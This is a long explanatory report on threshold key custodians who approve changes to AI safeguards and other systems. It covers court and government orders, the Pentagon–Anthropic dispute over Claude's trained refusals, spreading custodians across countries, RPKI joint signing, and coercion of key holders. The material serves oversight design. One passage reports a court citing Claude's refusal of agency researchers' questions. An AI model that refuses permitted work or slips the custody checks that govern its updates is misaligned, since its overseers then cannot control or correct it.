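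Technical capability notices apply to companies that provide communications services. They probably wouldn't cover a university chemist who holds a share, but they might cover a developer whose chatbot carries private messages. No court has decided either point.

Developers also receive orders in private lawsuits. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge hearing the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chatbot records it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this overrode its privacy promises. The duty to keep new records ended that September. The order was meant to preserve evidence, but it also suspended deletion, a privacy safeguard, for months. If custodians had guarded the deletion setting, they could have refused to sign the change, and the judge could then have held OpenAI in contempt.

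### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The best-known provision of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president require a company to accept defence contracts and fill them before other orders. Another lets the government demand information from industry. Most of the Act's powers lapse after a limited period unless Congress renews them.

The Defense Production Act's power to collect information is the clearest basis for demands on an AI developer. In October 2023 President Biden used it to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on it.

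The priority power could probably make a developer supply a model it already sells, ahead of commercial customers. It is much less clear whether it could force the developer to retrain the model without its refusals. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that a model without safeguards is a different product and that its limits on use are regular terms of sale. The government could reply that the change is a small adjustment, and that the president's power to allocate materials, services and facilities is broader than the rules for ordinary purchases. The different-product argument would be harder to make for a developer that already had an unguarded version on its servers, as Anthropic had with its "helpful only" models.

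The act is poorly suited to individual custodians. The lecturer does not sell signatures, so she would have no orders for the government to prioritize. The act would be easier to apply to an escrow company that charges for custody. No court has decided whether the government can use the act to force anyone to remove an AI safeguard.

### The Pentagon and Claude

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used its power as a customer to try to remove Anthropic's limits on the use of its Claude models. Anthropic supplied the models for national security work, including weapons development and offensive cyber operations, but its contract terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

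Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute, following the appeals court's opinion. In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei said publicly that officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its limits on Claude's use. Instead, on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

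The department relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In August a federal judge in California struck down the first designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The law behind that designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and the judge found no such threat. She also found that the government was punishing Anthropic for speaking out about AI policy, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026). Her permanent injunction remains in place.

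On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The law behind the designation, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, refers to "any person" instead of an adversary. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority concluded a supplier can be designated without a hostile motive. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic deliberately manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him accepting that the company had "noble intentions".

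The majority's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic's statement that a planned operation would break its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government's version after delivery, but the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also treated the department's failure to give Anthropic the legally required notice as a harmless error. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malicious intent under both laws.

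Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary almost unchecked power over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed similar rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Until it does, the second designation stays in force.

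No judge ordered Anthropic to change Claude, and the company kept its limits. But a developer that sells to the department would have to explain any outside custody gate to it. Custodians who could block an update that the military wanted might look like one more "person" able to interfere with the product. The gate could also reassure the department, because it would stop Anthropic from altering an approved model on its own during an operation. However, the majority objected to refusals already trained into the model, and a gate would preserve those.

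### Information, weakening and keeping

The strength of an order depends on both what it demands and who receives it. The ratings below are judgments based on the law as of late November 2026.

| Order | Strength of the legal basis | What no court has settled |
|---|---|---|
| Custodian or developer must produce records | Strong | How far a custodian's duty of confidentiality limits disclosure |
| Custodian must hand over a share | Fairly strong for decryption; weaker for signing | Whether a group of custodians counts as an organisation under the Fifth Amendment |
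| Custodian must sign a weaker release | Weak to moderate in the US | Whether the All Writs Act reaches outside custodians, and whether their signatures are protected speech |
| Developer must weaken a safeguard | Weak in the US for a model's refusals; stronger in the UK for encrypted communications | Whether the Defense Production Act covers retraining, and whether Apple's notice is lawful |
| Developer or custodian must keep a safeguard | Fairly strong where a contract or statute already requires it | Whether a chatbot's answers and refusals are the developer's speech |

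Custodians should mainly expect orders for information. If the chatbot from the chemistry example helped someone make a poison, the victim's family could subpoena the test results, the custodians' emails and their signed reasons for every refusal. A judge could limit who saw the dangerous answers but would be unlikely to withhold them entirely. Custodians who know this may write shorter and vaguer reasons, which would make their refusals less useful to the developer. They should agree in advance what they will record and keep to it.

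A government that seeks an order to weaken a safeguard is asking a judge to create a danger, or at least to overrule people appointed to prevent one. It would have to show why it needs the weaker model and why its own experts cannot build one. It would have a better case if it wanted a single altered copy to use on its own machines, as in the Apple dispute, than if it wanted looser settings for the public.

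Orders to keep a safeguard are easier to obey and to enforce. Suppose the developer wants to remove its chemistry filter, and a hospital whose contract promises one goes to court. A judge who expects the hospital to win and thinks the harm could not be undone later could forbid the change until trial. The custodians would comply by not signing a new manifest, and the loader would keep running the old one. Regulators have similar powers. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk or restrict the model, and fine a developer that does not comply.

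The developer might argue that it cannot be forced to make its chatbot refuse, just as it cannot be forced to make the chatbot speak. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, was not prepared at that early stage to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as protected speech. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling. If other judges disagree with her, both kinds of order will become harder to obtain.

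Custodians under an injunction to keep a filter may be in contempt if they approve any change to it, even a repair to stop it from crashing. They should ask the judge to exempt urgent repairs and to say who decides which repairs are urgent.

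## Does it help to spread the custodians over several countries?

One court can reach four of the accounting company's five custodians, and a prosecutor needs only three. If the court could reach only two, she would also need help from a custodian abroad, who could ignore her, or from a foreign court, which might take months to answer. The value of that obstacle depends on how often governments make such demands and how far their orders reach beyond their borders.

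### What it costs to share a government

When each custodian has a 5% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others, the chance of capture under 3-of-5 is about 0.12%. Now add a 2% chance each year that one government orders every custodian it can reach to hand over a share, and assume that they all obey. If three custodians live there, the order captures the key by itself, and the yearly risk is

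0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012 = 2.1%

If only two live there, the order yields two shares. The government then needs one more from the other three custodians, and there is a 14% chance that at least one of them is already compromised. The risk falls to

0.02 × 0.14 + 0.98 × 0.0012 = 0.4%

| Custodians this government can reach | Yearly chance of capture |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12% |
| One | 0.14% |
| Two | 0.4% |
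| Three, four or five | 2.1% |

The 2% is a guess, since nobody appears to have counted how often governments demand key shares. If the company splits its five custodians two, two and one among three countries, and each government has its own 2% chance of issuing such an order, the risk is about 0.8%. With one custodian in each of five countries, it is about 0.3%. These figures are based on the same chance for every government, and moving a custodian to a country where the police take whatever they want would increase the risk.

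Under the capture rule, no government should be able to reach t custodians, because it could then use the key. Under the blocking rule, no government should be able to reach n − t + 1 custodians, because it could stop every signature by forbidding them to sign. Both numbers are three in a 3-of-5 arrangement. In a 4-of-5 arrangement, two custodians are enough to block, so all five must live in different countries. If three of the five shared a country, a 2% chance of a court forbidding them to sign would raise the yearly risk of lockout from 2.3% to 4.2%.

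If the custodians are in only two countries, at least one government always has enough of them under its jurisdiction to force a signature or to block every signature. If one country has fewer than t of the n custodians, the other has at least n − t + 1, which is enough to block. A sound arrangement therefore needs at least three countries, for example a 3-of-5 scheme with custodians placed two, two and one.

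Breaking the blocking rule does less harm at an AI developer's gate, where the old manifest stays in force, than at the accounting company, where security repairs would stop. Neither rule helps if the company's own government goes to the company instead of the custodians.

### Who is within reach

A custodian's address does not reliably show which courts can give them orders. An American court can subpoena anyone served in the United States, even a visitor changing planes. It can also subpoena an American citizen or resident who is abroad if a judge finds that the evidence is necessary in the interest of justice and, in a civil case, that there is no other way to get it. Harry Blackmer, an oil executive living in Paris, ignored subpoenas to testify in the Teapot Dome bribery trials of the 1920s. The courts fined him $30,000 in each of two cases, to be collected from his American property,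 and the Supreme Court upheld the fines in 1932. This power does not extend to a foreigner who lives abroad and stays there.

Courts can reach companies more easily than people. In the early 1980s an American grand jury wanted records from the Cayman Islands branch of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank. Cayman law restricted their disclosure, but the bank also had an office in Miami. A judge fined it $25,000 a day until it complied, and an appeals court upheld the total of $1.825 million in 1984.

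Canadian courts take a similar view. McMillan's *Quebec Superior Court Orders That Corporations Must Provide Information to Police*, a law firm's note, describes a case about data stored in California and accessible only from there. The court held that it was enough for the company controlling the data to be located in Canada. Failing that, a "real and substantial connection" to Canada would be enough.

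The CLOUD Act of 2018 applies this reasoning to companies that offer communications, storage or computing to the public. They must produce data in their possession, custody or control wherever they keep it. In LeMagIT's *Données hébergées en Europe*, two lawyers warn that storing data in Europe therefore offers little protection if a company subject to American law controls it.

The lecturer offers no such service, so the CLOUD Act doesn't cover the memory stick in her desk. But if she backs up her share to an American cloud account, a prosecutor can get a warrant for the backup without contacting her. She should either encrypt the backup with a passphrase the cloud company doesn't have or not back up the share at all.

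Suppose the accounting company is American and appoints a new panel, with each custodian in a different country.

| Custodian | Lives in | Who else can probably reach them |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | United States | |
| Lecturer | Canada | United States, because she is an American citizen |
| Lawyer | France | Portugal, through EU evidence orders |
| Customer's security chief | Singapore | United States, because his employer holds the share and has a New York office |
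| Retired engineer | Portugal | France, through EU evidence orders |

The panel has five addresses, but it breaks both rules because the United States can reach three of its custodians. Replacing the lecturer with a Canadian colleague would fix this. The company would have to repeat the check whenever a custodian moved, changed employer or gained a second nationality by marriage.

Placing custodians in two European Union countries, such as France and Portugal, gives some legal separation, but less than placing them in countries that cooperate less closely. Under a European Investigation Order, a prosecutor in one member state can have the authorities of another search a building or question a witness. The second state normally has 30 days to accept the order and 90 more to carry it out. A newer regulation, applicable from 18 August 2026, lets prosecutors and judges send orders for stored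 data directly to service providers in other member states, with a deadline of ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. Denmark takes part in neither scheme, and Ireland takes part only in the newer one.

### Treaties and laws that forbid compliance

Prosecutors ordinarily get evidence from abroad through a treaty request. Their justice ministry writes to its counterpart in the other country, where prosecutors ask a judge for an order under local law. The other country can refuse, for instance if it considers the case political. The process is slow. A White House review panel estimated in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to fulfil the requests it received.

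A treaty request is more likely to obtain a custodian's key share than a signature. A French judge can use ordinary powers to seize a memory stick holding a share from a lawyer's office. But French law may not let the judge force the lawyer to sign a software update, and a treaty rarely adds that power. Spreading custodians over several countries therefore protects a signing arrangement best if each custodian's device can sign but never release its key.

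Some countries go further and punish people who answer foreign demands outside the treaties. A French law of 1968, since amended, forbids anyone to disclose economic, industrial or technical information for use as evidence in foreign proceedings, except through a treaty. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations and individuals to give foreign courts or police any data stored in China without official approval. A custodian can cite such a law to the foreign judge, but the French one may not cover a key share, because a prosecutor who wants the share to unlock an archive could argue that it is a tool rather than evidence.

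American judges do not treat foreign laws against handing over evidence as a complete excuse. In 1987 the Supreme Court held, in a case about a French aircraft maker, that the French law did not stop an American court from ordering the company to produce evidence. The judge has to weigh both countries' interests. French courts are known to have convicted only one person under the law in the following two decades, a lawyer whom they fined €10,000, and a judge who knows that will not think prosecution likely.

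### OVHcloud between Canada and France

A dispute over OVHcloud, a French hosting company, is testing these laws. In April 2024 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police obtained an order for subscriber and account data linked to four internet addresses, whose servers were in France, Britain and Australia. According to Techzine's *Canadian court may threaten European sovereignty*, the police went through OVHcloud's Canadian subsidiary instead of using the treaty between Canada and France. The company risked the French penalties of up to €90,000 and six months in prison if it obeyed, and contempt of court in Canada if it refused.

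On 25 September 2025 an Ontario judge rejected the company's objections. Heise's *Canadian Court* reports that the decision alarmed the French government. In privacylawyer.ca's *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a Canadian lawyer who helps companies respond to police demands wrote that such conflicts rarely get this far. The lawyer also wrote that the court was ordering a French company to break a law meant to protect France's sovereignty over data.

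OVHcloud still did not produce the data. On 31 July 2026 it confirmed that Canada had charged the French parent and the Canadian subsidiary with failing to comply and obstruction of justice. OVHcloud (2026) promised to contest the charges "fully and vigorously" and said France would process a treaty request within weeks. Part of its defence is that the group's companies are legally separate, according to *Le Canada menace d'attaquer en justice le Français OVHcloud* (Boero, 2026). No verdict appears to have followed by late November 2026.

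The border has so far kept the data from the police for more than two and a half years, but OVHcloud has been criminally prosecuted on two charges as a result. An unpaid volunteer could not fight such a case as a large company can. The obstruction charge should also worry any custodian who thinks refusing a foreign order merely gains time.

The police were able to act because of the Canadian subsidiary. A custodian with no office, staff or bank account in Canada would have been much harder to pursue, so a small local firm may be a safer choice than a famous international one. A Canadian government paper on cloud suppliers, reported in Castanet's *Data stored in Canada can be subject to foreign courts*, similarly warns that suppliers must obey the law of every country in which they operate. To keep full legal control, the government would have to run a service itself or use suppliers that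 operate wholly under Canadian jurisdiction. *Clarifying The Law On Digital And AI Sovereignty* (Bernier, 2026), a lawyer's survey, considers it more realistic to manage foreign access than to block it.

### Internet registries under pressure

The organisations that hand out internet addresses and names have longer experience of foreign demands. Five regional registries distribute the numerical addresses, and each is subject to the courts of the country where it is based. RIPE NCC, in Amsterdam, serves Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia.

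On 3 November 2011 a federal judge in New York, at the FBI's request, ordered all five registries to freeze the records of certain addresses. Criminals had used these addresses to control computers infected with the DNSChanger malware. The order did not bind RIPE NCC in the Netherlands, so the FBI asked the Dutch police for help. They issued their own order under a general provision of the Dutch Police Act. On 8 November, five days after the American order, RIPE NCC locked four blocks of addresses.

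The Dutch order ran until 22 March 2012, but RIPE NCC lifted the lock on 10 January, saying it saw "insufficient legal grounding to execute such an order" (RIPE NCC, 2012). It then sued the Dutch state to find out what it had to do in future. The prosecutor had reserved the right to seize the registry's "administration" without saying what that meant, according to Internet Governance Project's *Court says RIPE NCC has no standing in Ghostclick case* (2013). In February 2013 the court dismissed the claim because it saw no concrete threat of seizure, and it never decided whether the police order was lawful. Pawlik (2013), in *Handling Requests for Information, Orders and Investigations from Law Enforcement*, told members that RIPE NCC would not appeal and would carry out only legally binding orders.

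RIPE NCC obeyed first and took advice afterwards. Its role as custodian gave it no duty to anyone abroad who might have asked it to wait. A custody contract could create such a duty, for example by requiring the custodian to get a lawyer's opinion before acting on a request it can refuse without penalty.

ICANN is a California non-profit, so American litigants can sue it directly. Victims of terrorist attacks had won judgments worth hundreds of millions of dollars against Iran, Syria and North Korea, but the countries did not pay. In June 2014 the victims served papers on ICANN to seize the three countries' internet domains, .ir, .sy and .kp, and the supporting addresses. ICANN replied that a domain is not property, that the governments did not own these domains, and that it had no power to transfer them on its own.

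In *Weinstein v. Islamic Republic of Iran*, a trial judge ruled for ICANN in November 2014 because local law did not allow anyone to seize a country domain. The appeals court upheld the result for a different reason (Henderson, 2016). It assumed that the domains might be property but refused the seizure because of "the enormous third-party interests at stake" (quoted by the blog Domain Mondo). The people harmed would have included everyone with a website under .ir.

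The court had no doubt that it could give ICANN orders. The domains survived because a statute let the judges protect third parties. The same reasoning would help a custodian much less in a case that affected fewer third parties, such as a demand for a single customer's data.

Ukraine, by contrast, pressed ICANN without a court order. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Fedorov (2022), asked ICANN to sanction Russia by revoking .ru and two other Russian domains, helping to cancel security certificates for Russian sites and shutting down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg. CircleID's *Ukrainian Representatives to ICANN Ask for Russia's Domain to Be Revoked* reports that Ukraine also asked RIPE NCC to withdraw all its Russian members' IP addresses.

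ICANN's chief executive refused Ukraine's request on 2 March, writing that agreed global policies did not let ICANN disconnect a country's domain on its own initiative and that it had "no sanction-levying authority" (Marby, 2022). RIPE NCC's board also declared itself neutral. A clear written policy made these refusals easy, even though public sympathy was strongly with Ukraine. But Ukraine could not fine or jail anybody at either organisation, so the refusals are weak evidence of how they would respond to an order from their own governments.

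The DNSSEC root key is exposed to the US government even though its volunteers come from many countries. Both facilities are in the United States, and the staff there can use the key without the volunteers. Legal independence would require at least one facility in another country, run by staff whom US courts could not compel. Even then the independence would be partial, because ICANN would still be a California corporation.

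### Five registries and one signature

*Limiting the Power of RPKI Authorities* (Shrishak and Shulman, 2020) proposed threshold signing in response to cases like the Dutch order. Networks tell each other which internet addresses they can deliver traffic to, and for many years any network could claim another's addresses. RPKI is a system of signed records that list which network may announce which addresses. Networks that check these records discard any announcement that contradicts them.

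Most IP address holders let their regional registry keep the key that signs their records. A court with jurisdiction over the registry could therefore order it to replace a record, which would make the holder's network unreachable for everyone who checks the records.

In the proposal, the five registries jointly create a key for each member, so each registry holds one share and none ever has the whole key. A member who wants to change a record sends consent to all five. One registry starts the signature, and the others' software checks for the consent and stops if there is none. The finished signature looks like any other, so the networks that check records need no new software.

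Speed is evidently not the main obstacle to spreading the custodians over several countries. Shrishak and Shulman tested four versions on rented servers in Frankfurt, Virginia, Sydney, São Paulo and Mumbai, locations chosen to imitate the distances between the registries. The slowest produced 0.95 signatures a second (about 82,000 a day) and the fastest 3.54 (about 306,000 a day). All the registries together needed fewer than 20,000 on an average day. On 1 January 2020 they changed about ten times the usual number of records, and only the faster versions could have kept up.

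The prototype does well on the capture rule. In its two faster versions, three registries would have to collude to rebuild a key, and in the other two all five would. But it breaks the blocking rule, because signing stops if any registry is unavailable. If each of the five host governments had a 2% yearly chance of ordering its registry to stop, at least one would do so in 9.6% of years. Shrishak and Shulman note that a different protocol could tolerate absent registries. If any three registries could sign, three governments would have to order a stop in the same year to block signing, and the chance of that would be below 0.01%.

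A custodian's absence is a practical concern as well as a legal one. AFRINIC, the African internet address registry, spent years in litigation with one of its own members, and in 2023 a court in Mauritius put it under a receiver. A stoppage would be less disruptive than a takedown, because records that nobody renews expire and networks usually accept a route announcement for which they find no record.

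The consent rule has its own difficulty with fraud, because a swindler who tricked a registry into issuing addresses would never consent to give them back. The software could pass such cases to staff at the five registries to decide together, but the staff would be acting as a small international court without a treaty authorizing them.

Joint signing is useful for networks outside the territory of the government that can command their registry, such as a Ukrainian or Turkish network whose records are subject to a court in Amsterdam. In the mailing-list discussion *Implementing Decentralized RPKI with Blockchain Technology*, one network operator called the danger of government orders to registries overblown, since a government that can command a registry can also seize servers and make companies unplug their routers. That is right about networks inside the government's own territory, but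 another operator pointed out that registries serve many countries, so an order to one can disrupt networks across a border.

The registries have not adopted the idea. *pqRPKI* (2026), a proposal to protect the system against quantum computers, still describes five registries that each run their own top-level key. Shrishak and Shulman called their solution "purely technical" and said that legal and policy barriers remained.

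A registry's power over its members has grown. Shrishak and Shulman (2020) reported that only about 100 of 68,289 networks checked the records. Schulmann (2025, formerly spelled Shulman) reported in *Pruning the Tree* that almost 30% did so by April 2025, and that signed records covered over 55% of announced address blocks. The two counts probably used different methods, but a court order to a registry would clearly do far more damage now.

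### What foreign custodians cost a developer

An American AI developer that follows the placement rules has to give foreigners some power over its models, and three bodies of law complicate that.

Export controls are the first difficulty. Under the Commerce Department's rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States. If a company needs a licence to send someone a file, it also needs one to send them the decryption key or password when it knows that this will let them read the file without permission.

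One share of a 3-of-5 key cannot unlock anything by itself, but the capture rule allows at most two custodians in the developer's own country. At least three shares are therefore abroad, which is enough to rebuild the key. No official guidance appears to cover this case. The developer could argue that the custodians never receive the encrypted weights and that their devices send shares only to approved machines in the United States. The developer would be prudent to ask the department for a written opinion before sending the first share.

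How much this matters depends on whether the rules cover the weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule, not enforce it, and write a replacement. The developer's lawyers therefore have to check the current rules each time the developer appoints a custodian.

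A gate that only counts signatures avoids most of this, because a signing key does not unlock any technology. But custodians also read evidence, and if one of the chatbot's dangerous answers contains controlled technology for making chemical weapons, the developer may need a licence to send it to a chemist in France. It could send her a summary instead, but that might not be enough for her to judge by, since the chemist who refused manifest 42 did so only after reading the answers.

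Sanctions take effect more abruptly. When the US Treasury puts a person on its sanctions list, Americans may not pay them or accept services from them without a licence, and a wilful breach is punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Signing a release would probably count as a service. In 2025 the United States sanctioned the prosecutor and several judges of the International Criminal Court, some of them citizens of allied countries, so a custodian could be listed without any involvement in terrorism or arms dealing.

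The American government could therefore block a developer's gate without having jurisdiction over any foreign custodian. If it sanctioned three of them, the developer would have to stop accepting their signatures. Sanctioning respected outsiders over a chatbot filter would be extreme, but the blocking rule cannot prevent it, because the order binds the developer. The contract should name substitutes in advance and let the remaining custodians approve them, since otherwise the developer would choose the replacements.

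European law can have the same effect. The Dutch government regards internet addresses as economic resources under EU sanctions, so RIPE NCC freezes the registrations of members on the EU's list. These members keep their addresses but cannot transfer them or get more. RIPE NCC cited its neutrality in its answer to Ukraine, but neutrality does not exempt it from a regulation that binds every company in the Netherlands.

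The third difficulty is security clearances. American rules reserve them for citizens, with rare and limited exceptions. A company with classified contracts must also report foreign ownership, control or influence, which includes any power a foreign interest has to decide matters in a way that could harm the company's classified work, even if that power is never used. Three foreign custodians who could hold up a release for the Defense Department might well fall under this definition.

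The developer could build a separate gate for its classified models and appoint five cleared American custodians. These custodians could read the test results and meet in a secure room, and the department might prefer them to foreigners. But one government would have legal power over all five, and that government would be both the customer and the party most likely to want the safeguards changed.

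## How else can custodians be pressured, and what protects them?

A government with legal power over all five custodians may never need to use it, because officials can cancel a custodian's visa or freeze her research grant. People with no official power can offer her money, threaten her children or persuade the company to replace her. None of this requires a judge, so she gets no hearing where she can object.

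### Violence against key holders

Cryptocurrency owners have the most experience of violence aimed at keys, because anyone with the key can move the money at once and nobody can reverse the transfer. In a "wrench attack", criminals hurt or threaten the owner until he gives up the key or sends the money himself. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted 46 such attacks worldwide in 2026 up to late June, 12 of them successful, according to the Swedish news report *Våldsvåg mot ägare av krypto* (Dagens PS, 2026). The attackers took more than $30 million, compared with a record $58 million in all of 2025. *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (The Block, 2026) reports that 26% of attempts led to a payment, down from 67% in 2024, a fall that Chainalysis attributes to a wave of less selective attacks in France.

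The security company CertiK keeps its own list. Its *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* gives 72 attacks for 2025 and 41 for 2024, and The Block's *Crypto 'wrench attacks' persist as total climbs to 52* (2026) gives its count for the first half of 2026. Both companies think their figures are too low because many victims never report an attack.

Early on 21 January 2025, kidnappers took David Balland and his wife from their home in central France. Balland co-founded Ledger, whose backup service splits customers' secrets among three firms. The kidnappers held the couple in separate places and demanded a cryptocurrency ransom from another co-founder. They cut off one of Balland's fingers, and Ledger executives received a video of his hand, according to Fortune (2025). Police freed him on the night of 22 January and his wife the next day (Bloomberg Law, *French Crypto Startup Co-Founder Freed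 After Kidnapping*, 2025). Hogg's *French military police rescue co-founder of €1.3bn crypto startup Ledger* (2025) reports that police found her tied up in a van and arrested ten people. The kidnappers had received part of the ransom, but the authorities traced and froze almost all of it.

The kidnappers hurt one person to make another pay. Splitting a key does not prevent this, because two custodians may well sign to save a third. Chainalysis found that attackers targeted family members or acquaintances in 25–30% of cases by early 2026, up from almost none in 2021.

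These figures cover people with money to steal, so they are a poor guide to how often anyone would attack a chemist over a chatbot's filter. The accounting company's custodians are more exposed, because their key can be used to install a program on 40,000 computers that handle payrolls.

### Money, jobs and visas

A threshold makes bribery riskier because a briber has to approach at least three people. If each independently has a 30% chance of reporting the offer, there is a 66% chance that at least one will. A patient briber can lower that risk by choosing people with debts and starting with a harmless offer, such as a well-paid lecture.

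Ordinary income can influence a custodian without anyone making an offer. Suppose the testing laboratory that assesses the chatbot's filter gets 60% of its revenue from the developer. Its head knows that a third refusal in one year might put her staff's jobs at risk. The university chemist may take no fee while the developer pays for half the doctoral students in her department.

Governments can apply the same pressure through an employer. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in grants to Harvard University after it rejected a list of demands, and in May it tried to stop the university from enrolling foreign students. A federal judge quickly blocked the enrolment ban and in September ruled the freeze unlawful. Harvard could afford to sue, but a volunteer custodian whose dean asks her to give up the role because it annoys the government probably could not. A foreign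 custodian who travels to meetings in the United States also depends on a visa, and American courts rarely review a consulate's refusal to issue one.

The company can also replace a custodian who refuses to approve a release. The prospect of being replaced may be enough to make a custodian approve releases she would otherwise have rejected.

### Delays and distress signals

The 48-hour wait in the chatbot developer's loader gives custodians time to notice a stolen key or a colleague's mistake. CertiK recommends similar delays for large cryptocurrency withdrawals, along with arrangements that require several signatures.

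A 48-hour delay would have outlasted Balland's kidnappers, because police freed him within two days. But if nobody else can stop a signature during the delay, kidnappers have a reason to hold their prisoner for longer. The loader should therefore let any one custodian halt a pending release for a week, although a single stubborn or bribed custodian could then hold up a good release.

A custodian who is not acting freely can use a distress signal to warn colleagues. Cryptocurrency owners can hand a robber a decoy wallet holding a small but plausible sum. A custodian cannot hand over a decoy signature so easily, because the attacker can check it against the public key, so the signal works better in the conversation before signing. The custodians could agree to sign only after a video call in which each uses a set phrase. If someone leaves it out, a colleague halts the release.

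A distress phrase costs almost nothing, but people forget phrases they never need, so the custodians would have to rehearse it. A custodian whose child has been kidnapped may also decide not to give the signal. Distress codes are suitable only against criminals, because a custodian who uses one to defeat a court order, or who sets her device to erase its key when she enters a special PIN, risks prosecution for obstruction.

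### Hiding custodians and rotating them

Anonymity protects custodians from kidnappers and from hostile governments that might cancel their visas. But it also prevents customers from checking that five custodians are five different people, or that any of them understands chemistry. Somebody still has to keep the list of names, and thieves may try to steal it. Chainalysis thinks the most likely cause of the French attacks is a tax official who allegedly stole and sold files containing the names, addresses and holdings of wealthy cryptocurrency holders. Attacks in France rose from about 1.9 a month in 2025 to 4.6 a month in the first half of 2026. It seems better to publish custodians' names and keep their home addresses and travel plans private.

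Rotating custodians makes it harder to prepare an attack. The developer could appoint a pool of 30 custodians and draw five by lot after it submits each release. An attacker who has bribed six of the 30 would have a 4% chance of getting at least three of them on a given panel. With a fixed panel of five, bribing three is always enough. If the attacker could call for new draws, he would have a 57% chance of success within 20 attempts, so a resubmitted request must go back to the same panel. The main cost is finding, training and paying 30 qualified people.

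### Terms, pay and removal

Fixed terms protect custodians from being replaced by a company that wants more obliging ones. Each of the five custodians could serve a single five-year term, with one term ending every year. A company that filled every vacancy with a friend would then need between two and three years to appoint three. Because nobody can serve twice, no custodian has to please the company to be reappointed. The company could also pay each custodian's fees for the whole term into a trust at the start, so that a refusal would not affect the fees, but custodians who did little work would still be paid.

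The contract could let a custodian be removed only by a unanimous vote of the other four. If three votes were enough, three captured custodians could expel the two who might expose them. The loader has to enforce the same rule by accepting a new list of public keys only if four of the current custodians have signed it. Otherwise, the developer could ignore the vote and change the list itself.

Under this rule, a lazy or corrupt custodian keeps the post as long as one colleague votes against removal. An outside arbitrator could decide clear cases, such as a criminal conviction or three missed reviews in a row. A panel that chose its own successors could become a closed group, so the company or a public body should propose candidates, and the custodians should have only the power to reject them.

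### Public refusals and warrant canaries

Publishing refusals makes retaliation visible. If the hospital's engineer loses her job a week after she refuses a release, everyone can see that the refusal came first. But attackers can also learn from a published reason what a filter misses, so the custodians could announce a refusal at once and publish the details after the filter is repaired. Leaving out the custodians' names would protect them from angry customers but make retaliation against any one of them harder to see.

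A custodian under a gag order cannot disclose the order. Some organisations try to get around this with a warrant canary, a regular statement that they have received no secret order. If the statement stops appearing, readers can infer that an order has arrived. Reddit left its canary out of its March 2016 transparency report, and its chief executive said he had been advised not to comment either way. Riseup, an email service for activists, failed to renew its canary in late 2016 and disclosed in February 2017 that it had complied with two sealed FBI warrants.

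No American court appears to have decided whether the government can make someone keep publishing a false warrant canary. The rule against compelled speech favours the custodian, and Boing Boing's *Why the First Amendment means that the FBI can't force Apple* (2016) argued that it favoured Apple too. But a judge could treat stopping the canary as a breach of the gag order, since a canary's only purpose is to reveal such orders. Australia has made it a crime to reveal even that a certain kind of warrant for journalists' records does not exist.

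Canaries also give false alarms. If five custodians each publish a monthly statement, with a 2% chance of forgetting each one, the chance that at least one is missed in a year is about 70%. Readers would soon stop paying attention. Each custodian should therefore have a few days' grace and a colleague who sends reminders, though an unanswered reminder may reveal the order.

### Scattering shares among strangers

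Of these protections, only anonymity keeps an attacker from finding out who the custodians are. Matt Blaze, a cryptographer then at AT&T, designed a scheme in which even the key's owner does not know who they are. He described it in a 1996 draft, *Key Escrow without Escrow Agents*, and published a fuller version that year as *Oblivious key escrow*.

In his example, the owner splits a key into 5,000 shares, any 500 of which can rebuild it. The owner signs each share and attaches an identifier for the key and a policy stating when the holder may release the share. The owner then picks 5,000 computers at random from all those on the internet running the escrow software, and sends one share to each through a channel that hides who is communicating with whom. Finally, the owner destroys their own copies of the shares and the list of recipients.

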